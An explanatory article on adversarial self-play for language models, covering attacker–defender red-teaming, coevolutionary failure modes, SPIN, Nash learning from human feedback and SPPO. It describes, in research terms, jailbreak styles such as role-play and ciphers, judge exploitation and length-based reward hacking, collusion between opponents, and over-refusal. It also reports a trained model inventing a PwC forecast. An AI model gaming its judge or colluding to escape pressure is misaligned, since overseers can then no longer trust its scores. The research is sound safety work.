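# Adversarial self-play between language models in training and red-teaming

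## Scoring a model against an opponent that is also learning

Adversarial self-play methods train a model by scoring it in competition with an opponent that is also learning. The approach comes from games. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, became one of the best players in the world by playing against itself, and researchers later used competition to train Go programs and simulated robots. Backgammon may have suited the method unusually well. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on competition between evolving programs, points to the dice and to how easily the lead can change during play, and notes that other games had by then given weaker results.

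Developers now apply self-play to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some want a model that reasons or argues better. Others want one that is harder to misuse, and they use self-play to automate red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before an outsider does.

Strictly, self-play means training a model against copies or earlier versions of itself, or letting one model play both roles. Co-training means updating two opposing models during the same run, whether or not they share weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A frozen opponent does not learn while the other side trains. In practice, developers mix these arrangements. For example, a developer may freeze last week's copy of a model, train against it, and then freeze the result as the next opponent.

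### Policies, rewards and preferences

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. It can then continue almost any document, including a dangerous one, and later training changes which continuations are more likely. At this stage researchers call the model a policy, written π(y|x), which gives a probability to every response y to a prompt x. A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores one response. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each receives a reward, and a small change to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

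Many qualities that developers want, such as tact, are hard to score with a formula. Instead, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These choices are commonly assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked, and if the gap is wide, the answer with the higher reward is almost certain to be picked. Some methods fit a separate reward model to the choices, while others train the policy directly on the pairs.

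The usual objective also charges the policy for drifting:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E averages over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference model, π_ref, is normally a copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward is only a proxy for what they want, and without it a policy often produces strange, badly written text that scores well.

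### Attacker, defender and judge

Safety training sets an attacker against a defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to cause a failure, such as a disguised request for harmful instructions or text hidden in a web page to redirect an agent that reads it. The defender must answer safely and usefully. A judge, which can be a classifier, another language model or a person, decides the outcome and so determines the reward for both. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that get a response the judge rates harmful. A lower ASR is better for the defender, but a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so developers also track over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

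Game theory supplies the vocabulary for what such a contest might converge to. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Write u(A, D) for the attacker's payoff when attacker A meets defender D, so that the defender receives −u(A, D). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, A\* and D\*, from which neither side gains by changing its own alone:

u(A, D\*) ≤ u(A\*, D\*) ≤ u(A\*, D) for every other A and D

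In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. The definition of equilibrium concerns only stability, though people sometimes read more into it. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, observe that equilibrium solutions need not perform well. The random player of rock-paper-scissors cannot lose on average, but also wins nothing extra from an opponent who always plays Rock. Real attacker and defender rewards are often not exactly zero-sum. Once the designer adds a bonus for useful answers or for varied attacks, both sides can gain at once.

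### What the designer fixes and what the opponent sets

The defender's score in such a run depends on several ingredients. The designer chooses the judge, the seed prompts from which the attacker starts, and the rules: how many turns the exchange lasts, what the attacker can see, how long a prompt may be. The attacker's behaviour comes from the attacker's own training. In symbols, with J for the judge's verdict,

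score(D, A) = average of J(s, a, d) over seeds s, attacks a written by A, and responses d written by D

J, the seeds and the rules stay fixed unless the designer changes them, but A changes at every update. The defender's score can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 in an afternoon, even if its weights have not changed, because the attacker has learned something.

A model's score against a learning opponent depends on the opponent as well as on the model's own quality. Biologists and computer scientists call such a score relative fitness. It is well studied in evolutionary computing, a field that improves programs by mutation and selection. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms score each candidate with a fixed, external function. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes how fitness in competitive coevolution instead arises within the process, usually as the proportion of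 victories against other evolving individuals.

In 1990, W. Daniel Hillis was trying to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Standard evolution stalled on poor designs. Hillis then evolved a second population, made up of lists, and rewarded each list when networks failed to sort it. The best resulting network needed only one more comparison than the best-known solution. In *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, Casas (2015) criticizes Hillis, with some justification, for measuring his results loosely. Still, the experiment showed why a learning opponent is useful. The tests get harder as the solutions improve, and nobody has to write them by hand.

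When a model's opponent is also learning, the model's score no longer reliably measures its progress. Cartlidge argues that a graph of relative fitness over time is uninformative, because fitness at generation 0 and fitness at generation 1 are different variables. The line can rise because one side improved or because its opponents got worse, and it can stay flat because both sides are stagnating or, as Simione and Nolfi point out, because both are improving at the same speed. Even within a single generation, any ranking of individuals that met different opponents is a noisy estimate, according to *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020), a review that treats the two populations as attacks and defences.

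Judge exploitation means gaining reward from a fixed judge's errors instead of from the behaviour the judge was meant to reward. An attacker might learn to draw out harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones, and a defender might learn phrasing that the judge always passes. A stronger opponent does not fix this, because the same faulty judge scores both sides.

### How contests between learners fail

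Cycling means returning to old strategies, so that each step wins but nothing improves overall. It becomes likely when superiority is intransitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, write that a population moving through such a loop "chases its own tail". They add that it is often hard to know in advance whether a task contains such loops.

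Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, built a case where cycling was certain. They evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player was defined by its percentages for Rock, Paper and Scissors, and played ten-bout games against every member of the other population. In the reported run, the best player of population B chose Paper every time at generation 120. Population A moved to Scissors within five generations. B answered with Rock, A moved to Paper by generation 140, and B returned to Paper around generation 165. A full cycle took roughly 40 generations. The balanced strategy was always only a few mutations away, but neither population settled on it because any temporary bias in one favored bias in the other.

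When the players were more complex machines that reacted to the opponent's previous move, though still small, the cycling continued but lost its regular period. It then looked much like random drift on the plot researchers commonly use to detect cycles, which makes it harder to spot. Irregular cycling also seems more likely than regular cycling in any realistic system.

Forgetting is the loss of the ability to beat an earlier opponent that a model no longer meets. It can happen even in a game with no intransitive loop. Cartlidge explains that individuals earn reward only for outdoing their contemporaries, so earlier adaptations can disappear without lowering the score. Forgetting requires only that the old opponent has left the training mix, which is why many of the remedies in this literature store past opponents or maintain several populations. Forgetting can cause cycling if an opponent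 rediscovers the attack that the defender no longer resists.

A model overspecialises when it becomes good against the opponents it meets in training but weak against others. Cartlidge illustrates this with two populations of tennis players. One side exploits the other's slow reactions by hitting harder, both sides escalate in power, and their agility, accuracy and stamina decline. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge link the risk to tasks with several objectives, where opponents can compete on one dimension and neglect the others. Safety is such a task, since a model may face many kinds of attack in many languages.

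Two learning opponents collude when they settle into behaviour that puts little pressure on either. Suppose two populations of chess players meet in pairs of games, alternating colours. If everyone deliberately loses when playing black, everyone wins half of their games and nobody has to learn chess. Cartlidge gives a real parallel from the trenches of the First World War, where opposing troops fired artillery at the same time each day and held fire at mealtimes, until their officers rotated the units and ordered raids. Collusion requires that both sides can reach an acceptable score without pressing each other. When the payoff between two models is exactly zero-sum, there is no outcome that both prefer, but any bonus that both can collect increases the danger. Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically to prevent collusion.

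The score does not reveal it, either. In another of his examples, one population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. When both play well, each succeeds 50% of the time. A population of predictors also scores 50% if half of them always guess heads and half always guess tails, but each one is brittle. A predictor that always guesses heads fails against a generator that mostly produces tails.

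### An experiment on disengagement

Disengagement is the loss of the learning signal when one side nearly always wins. If every defender loses to every attacker, the scores no longer show which defender is slightly better, so selection can't favor it. This happens when the contest is asymmetric, meaning easier for one side than for the other. Cartlidge studied it with an adaptation of the number games introduced by Watson and Pollack. The experiment has become a standard reference point because players' true quality is visible in this game.

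Each individual was a string of 100 bits, all starting at 0, and its quality was the number of 1s. Two populations of 25 evolved against each other. Each individual faced five random opponents and scored a point whenever it had more 1s than its opponent. Selection used only these scores, so the algorithm had no direct measure of quality. The best scorer in a random group of five became a parent, and each bit of its offspring had a 3% chance of mutating. Cartlidge gave one population, which he called parasites, an advantage by biasing its mutations toward 1. A mutated bit in a parasite became 1 with probability 0.75 in some runs and 0.9 in others, while a mutated bit in the other population, the hosts, became 1 or 0 with equal probability.

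With the milder tilt, both populations improved at first, and the system came close to the maximum between generations 100 and 150. But from generation 150 to 175, and again from 250 to 500, no host could beat any parasite, and both populations fell back towards what mutation alone produces, about 50 ones for the hosts and 75 for the parasites. They began improving again only when a chance run of mutations allowed some hosts to beat parasites. With the stronger tilt, no host could beat any parasite within 50 generations, and the hosts never recovered.

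The winning side lost quality too. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) explains that drift during disengagement is random, so a population near the optimum will probably degenerate. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge later ran a similar game with different settings. Two populations with the same mutation bias of 0.5 stayed engaged and both reached 100 ones, while populations with biases of 0.25 and 0.75 disengaged.

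Cartlidge's remedy was to stop rewarding parasites for total victory. If x is the share of contests that a parasite wins, its fitness becomes

f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v, the "virulence", lies between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1 more wins always mean more fitness. At v = 0.75 the peak sits at a 75% win rate, and a parasite that wins every time scores only 0.89. At v = 0.5 a parasite does best by winning half of its contests and gets nothing for winning all of them. A setting of 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged under both tilts. Introducing it after the populations had separated did nothing for the strongly tilted run, so a designer who waits for the signal to vanish may have waited too long.

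Populations also learn less from softer opponents. Cartlidge tested this with a simple form of self-play, in which a single population competed against itself. This removes the asymmetry and, in a game with only one dimension, keeps the population engaged for as long as its members differ. The average individual reached 99.1% of the maximum at full virulence, 94.8% at 0.75 and 75.1% at 0.5. The best opponent is therefore the strongest one that still loses sometimes. Randomly drawn opponents that did not learn put constant but weak selection pressure on the hosts, which reached around 60 ones, compared with 50 under mutation alone.

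Language models can lose the training signal in the same way as evolving populations, but the consequences may differ. Evolving populations decay because mutations continue without selection. A language model under reinforcement learning changes through its reward, and when all its sampled responses earn the same reward, a method that compares them with each other gets no gradient from the reward. The model then stalls, or the reference penalty pulls it back towards its starting point, so a plateau should be more common than a collapse.

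### Three attacks and one guard

In a simple example of cycling during training, an attacker can disguise a harmful request by wrapping it in role-play, translating it into a rare language, or writing it in a cipher. The defender can guard against only one of these at a time. An attack always fails against a defender that guards against it and always succeeds against one that doesn't. At the start, the defender guards against the cipher, and the attacker uses role-play and succeeds 100% of the time. The defender then switches its guard to role-play, and the success rate falls to 0%. The attacker switches to translation, and the rate returns to 100%.

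The table shows this contest alongside a second one, in which the defender keeps each guard it learns and can hold all three at once.

| Event | Current attack | Success now, one guard | Average over all three styles, one guard | Success now, guards kept | Average over all three styles, guards kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Role-play | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Defender updates | Role-play | 0% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
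| Attacker switches | Translation | 100% | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| Defender updates | Translation | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker switches | Cipher | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Defender updates | Cipher | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker switches | Role-play | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

With one guard, two of the three styles always get through, so the average stays at 67% however long the contest runs. Each defender update completely blocks the current attack but leaves the defender as exposed overall as before. With room for three guards, the same sequence of attacks and updates lowers the average to 33% and then to 0%, where it stays. The success rate against the current attack is identical in the two contests for the first four rows, so an engineer watching only that number during those rows could not tell which contest was running.

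The one-guard game has a Nash equilibrium in which the defender picks its guard at random, each with probability one third, and the attacker picks its style the same way. Any attack then succeeds two times in three, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The average success rate is still 67%, but no attacker can now average more than that, whereas an attacker facing a fixed guard can succeed 100% of the time. Updates that always answer the latest attack do not reach this equilibrium, just as the rock-paper-scissors populations did not reach theirs.

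A defender with capacity for three guards can still lose one. If learning the translation guard overwrites the role-play guard, and nothing in the current round penalises the loss, the contest cycles as before, this time because of forgetting. A defender could also block all three styles of attack by refusing every request that looks unusual. This is over-refusal, and only a judge that rewards useful answers would detect it. Because the example contains exactly three attacks, the final zeros in the table mean the defender is safe. In a real run, the same zeros might mean that the attacker had stopped finding new attacks, which is disengagement.

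Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is progress against current competitors, historical progress is progress against earlier ones as well, and global progress holds against all possible competitors. The defender with one guard makes local progress at every update but never historical or global progress. Telling these apart requires matches that did not take place during training. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed waiting until a run was over, then playing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every earlier generation. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 published plots of such matches. Of these, 8 showed steady progress, 4 showed none, and 10 showed an irregular patchwork that either cycling or random drift can produce.

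Matches against ancestors still use opponents from the same run. Cross-play comes closer to measuring global progress because it tests a model against opponents from a different training run or method. In the one-guard contest, the training log recorded a win after every update, but a test that covered all three styles would return 67% each time, so the wins alone were not evidence that the model was improving.

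## Fine-tuning against earlier versions of the same model: SPIN and preference self-play

Some of the earliest self-play methods for language models trained a model against its own previous version, on ordinary requests, to improve its answers in general. Neither version played an attacker or defender. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these methods, called SPIN. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a set of reference answers by raising the probability of each one. The first pass or two over the set helps, but further passes add little and can make the model worse. SPIN improves the model further with the same answers by pairing them with the model's own attempts.

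### One round of SPIN

Each round starts with a frozen copy of the current model, π_t. For every prompt x in the fine-tuning set, the frozen copy writes an answer y′, which is paired with the reference answer y. The developer then trains a new model, π, to tell the two answers apart. That new model writes the answers for the next round.

A language model has no output labelled "human" or "machine", so SPIN infers the label from the probabilities the model assigns to answers. If the new model gives an answer a higher probability than the frozen copy did, SPIN treats this as evidence that the answer came from the reference set. The same weights can therefore both classify answers and generate them, because raising the probability of reference-like answers also makes the model more likely to write them.

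Chen and colleagues derive this in two stages. First, they define a detector f that should score reference answers above machine answers. Then they look for a writer that scores well on f, minus λ times its KL divergence from the previous writer. For any f, the best such writer has probabilities proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp(f(x, y)/λ). Solving for f gives λ log(π/π_t), apart from a term that cancels within each pair, and putting this back into the detector's objective leaves a single loss:

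L(π) = E[ ℓ( λ log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − λ log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)) ) ], where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^−z)

The first logarithm grows when the new model gives the reference answer more probability than the frozen copy did. The second measures the same change for the machine's answer and is subtracted, so the loss also falls when the new model makes that answer less likely. The function ℓ decreases more and more slowly as the gap widens, so pairs that the model already separates well have little influence. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss has the same form as direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs in which a person or a model has picked the better answer. SPIN always treats the reference answer as the better one, so it doesn't need a judge.

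### Why the training stops

If the frozen copy already writes answers with exactly the probabilities found in the reference data, y and y′ come from the same distribution, so any pair of answers is equally likely in either order. A change to the model that produces a gap of z in one order produces −z in the other. Because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is at least ℓ(0), which is log 2. The current model's loss is already log 2, so no update can lower it.

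If the model's distribution π_t differs from p_data, the distribution of reference answers, a small move towards p_data reduces the loss. The loss initially falls at a rate proportional to KL(p_data ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ p_data), which is zero only when the distributions match. The proof assumes that the model can represent p_data exactly and that the developer chooses a suitable λ.

Chen and colleagues also work out where a perfectly optimized round would end:

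π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · (p_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(1/λ)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first appears 80% of the time in the reference data but 20% of the time in the model's output. If each round is trained to the exact minimum, λ = 2 raises the model's 20% to 50%, 67% and 74% in successive rounds, while λ = 1 raises it to 80% in one round. Below λ = 0.5, each such round overshoots and ends further from the target than it began. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the first three of their four rounds. Their runs did not diverge, presumably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. Matching the data is therefore a fixed point, but the formula alone doesn't explain why practical runs approach it.

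### The gains and the ceiling

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already been fine-tuned on the UltraChat dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and ran four rounds of training. From the second round on, they combined the newly generated answers with those from the previous round, so the training data included answers from two versions of the model. The table shows the scores on six public benchmarks, with separate columns for grade-school mathematics (GSM8k), resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

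| Model | Average of six | GSM8k | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| After round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| After round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

One more pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the starting model's average score to 57.23, so the improvement did not come from extra exposure to the data. Training longer within the first round did not match the results of a second round, which suggests that refreshing the opponent mattered. A version trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs scored 61.31, less than SPIN scored after two rounds. These are small models from early 2024, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

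SPIN's training loop needs no help from people or stronger models, as Chen and colleagues say. But the "human" answers in their experiments came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Those models were more capable than the one being trained, so SPIN may be closer to imitating them than the name self-play suggests.

The match was also imperfect. When asked how commuters travel in Southampton, the starting model made up exact percentages. After one round, the model gave a general description instead, which was closer to the reference answer. But when asked about the economy of Horsham, the model after three rounds cited a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a supposed PwC report, while the reference answer was only a statement that the data was lacking.

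A fixed target limits how far SPIN can improve a model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They interpret the shrinking gains (2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points) as a sign that SPIN is approaching this limit. However, they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, and either change would have shrunk the gains anyway. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, describe a similar flattening in mathematics models trained on their own selected answers. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third iteration, after which more rounds helped little or made it worse. They blame a buildup of noise in the model's self-generated labels. SPIN shouldn't suffer from this in the same way, because it always treats the model's own answers as the losing side. The comparison is therefore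 better evidence for diminishing returns in general than for where SPIN's limit is.

SPIN is only weakly adversarial. Its opponent stays frozen during each round and is not trained to win. The loss depends on the opponent, but the underlying goal is to match fixed reference data, so the model's success depends very little on how it compares with the opponent. A vanishing training signal means that the model has matched its target, whereas in a more adversarial setup it might mean that one side had become too weak to compete. Training also can't cycle through strategies that beat one another, because the reference answer always wins. However, the model has no incentive to become better than its data.

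### Scoring a policy by its win rate

A second group of methods drops the reference answers and lets the model compete with itself for a judge's approval. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, begin with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer y to y′. They then look for the policy

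π\* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average over prompts and over answers from the two policies. In words, π\* is the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. One side's win rate is always 1 minus the other's, and both can choose from the same answers, so the best achievable worst case is 50%. When both sides play π\*, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

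Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the same solution the minimax winner, a term from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's votes. They prove that training needs only one learner. Two copies that start alike and update by the same rule in a symmetric game stay alike, so a single copy can play both parts. In practice, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares them with each other, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

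If a single reward score explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximizes that reward. The two differ when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Three answers that beat each other

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B, and C, to the same prompt. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. This can happen even if each person is consistent. For example, 20% of people might rank the answers A, B, C, another 20% B, C, A, and another 20% C, A, B, while the remaining 40% rank them at random.

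No reward can describe these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Nor is there a single best answer, as each loses 60% of the time to one of the others. Write p_A, p_B and p_C for the probabilities with which a policy gives the three answers. The answers' win rates against that policy are

A: 0.5 + 0.1(p_B − p_C)
B: 0.5 + 0.1(p_C − p_A)
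C: 0.5 + 0.1(p_A − p_B)

All three win rates equal 50% only if the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against any other policy, at least one answer wins more than half of its comparisons, so the even mixture is the only equilibrium.

As in rock-paper-scissors, a model that always switches to the best reply never finds this mixture, and goes from A to C to B and back to A. Smaller steps have the same problem. A standard rule, multiplicative weights, increases each answer's probability according to its current win rate:

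π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

Here η is the step size. The table follows this rule through one lap.

| Current policy (A / B / C) | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Answer with the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 50% | 46% | 54% | C |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 46% | 54% | 50% | B |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 54% | 50% | 46% | A |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

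With very small steps, the policy passes through the first three rows in turn and returns to the first. Near the even mixture, each cycle takes about 109/η updates. With larger steps, the policy spirals slowly outwards, because every update made away from the equilibrium increases the KL divergence of the policy from the even mixture. The preferences and the update rule together cause the cycling, so more training or a more accurate judge would not stop it.

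Munos and colleagues use a similar three-way loop to compare the equilibrium with ordinary reward training. In their example, three groups of people disagree. If one group goes from very slightly smaller than the others to very slightly larger, the best policy under a fitted reward switches from always giving one answer to always giving another. The equilibrium keeps all three answers and changes their shares smoothly, which they consider better aligned with a diverse population. Their argument is fair for questions of taste but weaker for questions of fact, since a mixture that no rival beats on average may still contain wrong answers that people like.

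### Making the updates settle

One remedy is to average the policies from every round. In the example, a policy that keeps cycling spends equal time on each side of the loop, so its average is close to the even mixture.

Suppose the learner's average regret over T rounds is at most ε, meaning that no fixed answer would have done better against the sequence of policies than the learner did by more than ε on average. Each policy plays against itself and so wins 50% of the time, which means no fixed answer would have won more than 50% + ε of the time against the sequence. The averaged policy is a random draw from that sequence, so an answer's win rate against it equals the answer's average win rate against the sequence. Therefore, no answer beats the averaged policy more than 50% + ε of the time. Swamy and colleagues prove this for any learning rule whose average regret goes to zero. Wu, Sun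 and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, prove a version for their own method, SPPO, in which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Both proofs concern the average policy, so the newest policy can keep cycling forever. Swamy and colleagues show this with a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. They set up the preferences so that any final position lost to positions a little further round the circle, and positions near the centre lost to positions further out. During training, the robot's final position kept "continuously sweeping out full circles" at a radius of about 10. The average policy was a solution, even though the robot's final position never settled. They tested their method on control tasks like this and left language models to later work.

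Averaging is awkward for language models because it requires keeping every version and choosing one at random for each prompt. Averaging the versions' weights generally does not average their behavior. The proofs also assume that the model can produce any probabilities the update rule specifies and that the estimated win rates are accurate.

Another remedy changes the game so that the newest policy converges by itself. Munos and colleagues add the usual charge for drifting from a reference model, applied to both players:

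P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium for any τ above zero. The Nash-MD algorithm plays the current policy against an opponent slightly closer to the reference model, with probabilities proportional to π_t^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ). Each update also starts from this blended policy. The repeated pull towards the reference makes the policy spiral in to the equilibrium instead of circling it. After T updates, with a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The algorithm doesn't need to store earlier models.

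The guarantee also applies only to a tabular policy, which holds a separate adjustable probability for every possible answer, and to known preferences. A neural network satisfies neither condition. The bound is loose when the penalty is light: bringing it down to 1 takes about 800 updates with τ = 0.1 and about 80,000 with τ = 0.01. The policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, so the result depends partly on the starting model. Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's weights are a moving average of past weights, a technique later adopted in safety training for prompt generators.

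*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the gap between tabular policies and neural networks by analysing parameterised policies. It gives a high-probability guarantee that the latest policy converges under simple self-play, but also identifies a possible instability in the updates. To fix this, it proposes placing the updates inside a proximal-point scheme, a method that generally solves a sequence of easier problems, each anchored to the previous solution.

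### What happened with language models

Munos and colleagues trained summarization models against several of these opponents and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. A model trained only against the frozen starting model beat that starting model 94.3% of the time. A model trained by plain self-play beat the starting model 98.3% of the time and the model trained on the frozen opponent 78.9% of the time. Training against the frozen opponent probably did worse because of disengagement, since that opponent came to lose nearly every comparison. Nash-MD with a small share of the reference model in its opponent beat plain self-play 59.2% of the time.

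Averaging had mixed results. The averaged policy beat the final one 65.9% of the time in one Nash-EMA run, but 48.0% of the time in another with a faster moving average. Munos and colleagues did little tuning and did not claim to have shown that any method was superior.

Wu and colleagues trained SPPO with a simpler update. For each prompt the current model writes five answers, and PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them. Training then minimizes the squared difference

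( log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η(P̂(y) − ½) )²

where P̂(y) is the answer's average win rate among the five. An answer that wins half of its comparisons should keep its old probability, and one that wins more should gain. To match earlier methods, Wu and colleagues trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers of each five.

Training ran for three rounds, each on about 20,000 prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. On this benchmark, after a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% in successive rounds. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. Gains were smaller on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. The Mistral model's average on the six tests used for SPIN rose from 65.7 to 66.7 in the first round, barely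 changed in the second, and fell to 66.4 in the third.

These runs differ greatly from the setting of the theorem, which covers the averaged policy and a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Wu and colleagues evaluated individual versions and set η to 1,000 for a three-round run. Taken literally, that setting would multiply the probability of an answer with a 60% win rate by e^100. Short fine-tuning presumably produces a far smaller change, so the learning rate and the length of training determined how far the model moved. The good results are evidence that the method works for a few rounds, but not that it found an equilibrium.

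Wu and colleagues also played the versions against each other, with PairRM as the judge, and found that later versions beat earlier ones. Simione and Nolfi call this historical progress. It is evidence against a short cycle, but three rounds may be too few to complete a long one.

The first problem to appear was judge exploitation. Wu and colleagues ran a rival method, identity preference optimization (IPO), with the same judge for three rounds. PairRM rated the last IPO model above the last SPPO model, but IPO's corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 23.8% to 20.1% over those rounds, while its average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO had exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. SPPO's answers also lengthened, from 1,676 to 2,163 characters, so it reduced the problem without removing it. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies another weakness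 in SPPO, which does not calibrate the size of its preference margins. If a judge strongly favors one of two answers with almost the same meaning, SPPO pushes their probabilities far apart. S-SPPO adjusts the margin for their similarity.

### How much of the contest is cyclic

Most real contests mix a ranking with some loops, and Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 how to separate the two. Let m(i, j) be the probability that i beats j, minus one half, and let f(i) be the average of m(i, j) over all opponents j, including i itself. The difference f(i) − f(j) is the transitive part, which a single score per player fully describes. The rest of m(i, j) is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for each player over all opponents.

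In the three-answer example, every f is zero, so the game is purely cyclic. Suppose instead that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The scores f are then 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The scores alone would give A a 60% win rate against B, B a 60% win rate against C, and A a 70% win rate against C. The remainder adds 10 points to each of the first two rates and subtracts 10 from the third, which is the same loop as in the earlier example. A still beats both other answers, so always answering A is the equilibrium, and self-play would settle there. A large cyclic part does harm only when it outweighs the differences in quality among the best options.

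Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often language-model judges produce such loops. They had each judge compare answers from three models at a time and counted the instructions on which its preferences formed a loop. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the rate was 4.0% when the three models clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% throughout. Choosing at random in each comparison would produce loops 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's loops probably reflect an inability to tell the answers apart more than any stable preference.

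The increase among similar models matters for self-play, which draws both answers from the same policy and so compares near-equals. However, when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no loops among the 20 models, meaning no case in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. They made each comparison in both orders to offset the judge's bias towards one position. The milder kind of intransitivity remained, and it was enough for the choice of baseline to change the models' ranking. This is a reason for caution about small differences in scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a single baseline.

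The summarization results of Munos and colleagues contain a loop between whole models. The averaged Nash-EMA policy beat the ordinary reward-trained model 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained model beat plain self-play 51.1% of the time, and plain self-play beat the averaged policy 51.2% of the time, though margins this thin could easily be noise.

Newer judges still have the problem. On long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The rate also depends on how researchers extract the verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), direct pairwise ranking produced intransitive results, while some methods that use the judge's whole distribution of verdicts produced a negligible amount. Rewording the instructions seems less promising. *ELSPR* (2025) notes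 that earlier trials of six prompt templates brought only limited improvements, and instead removes inconsistent preferences from the judge's training data.

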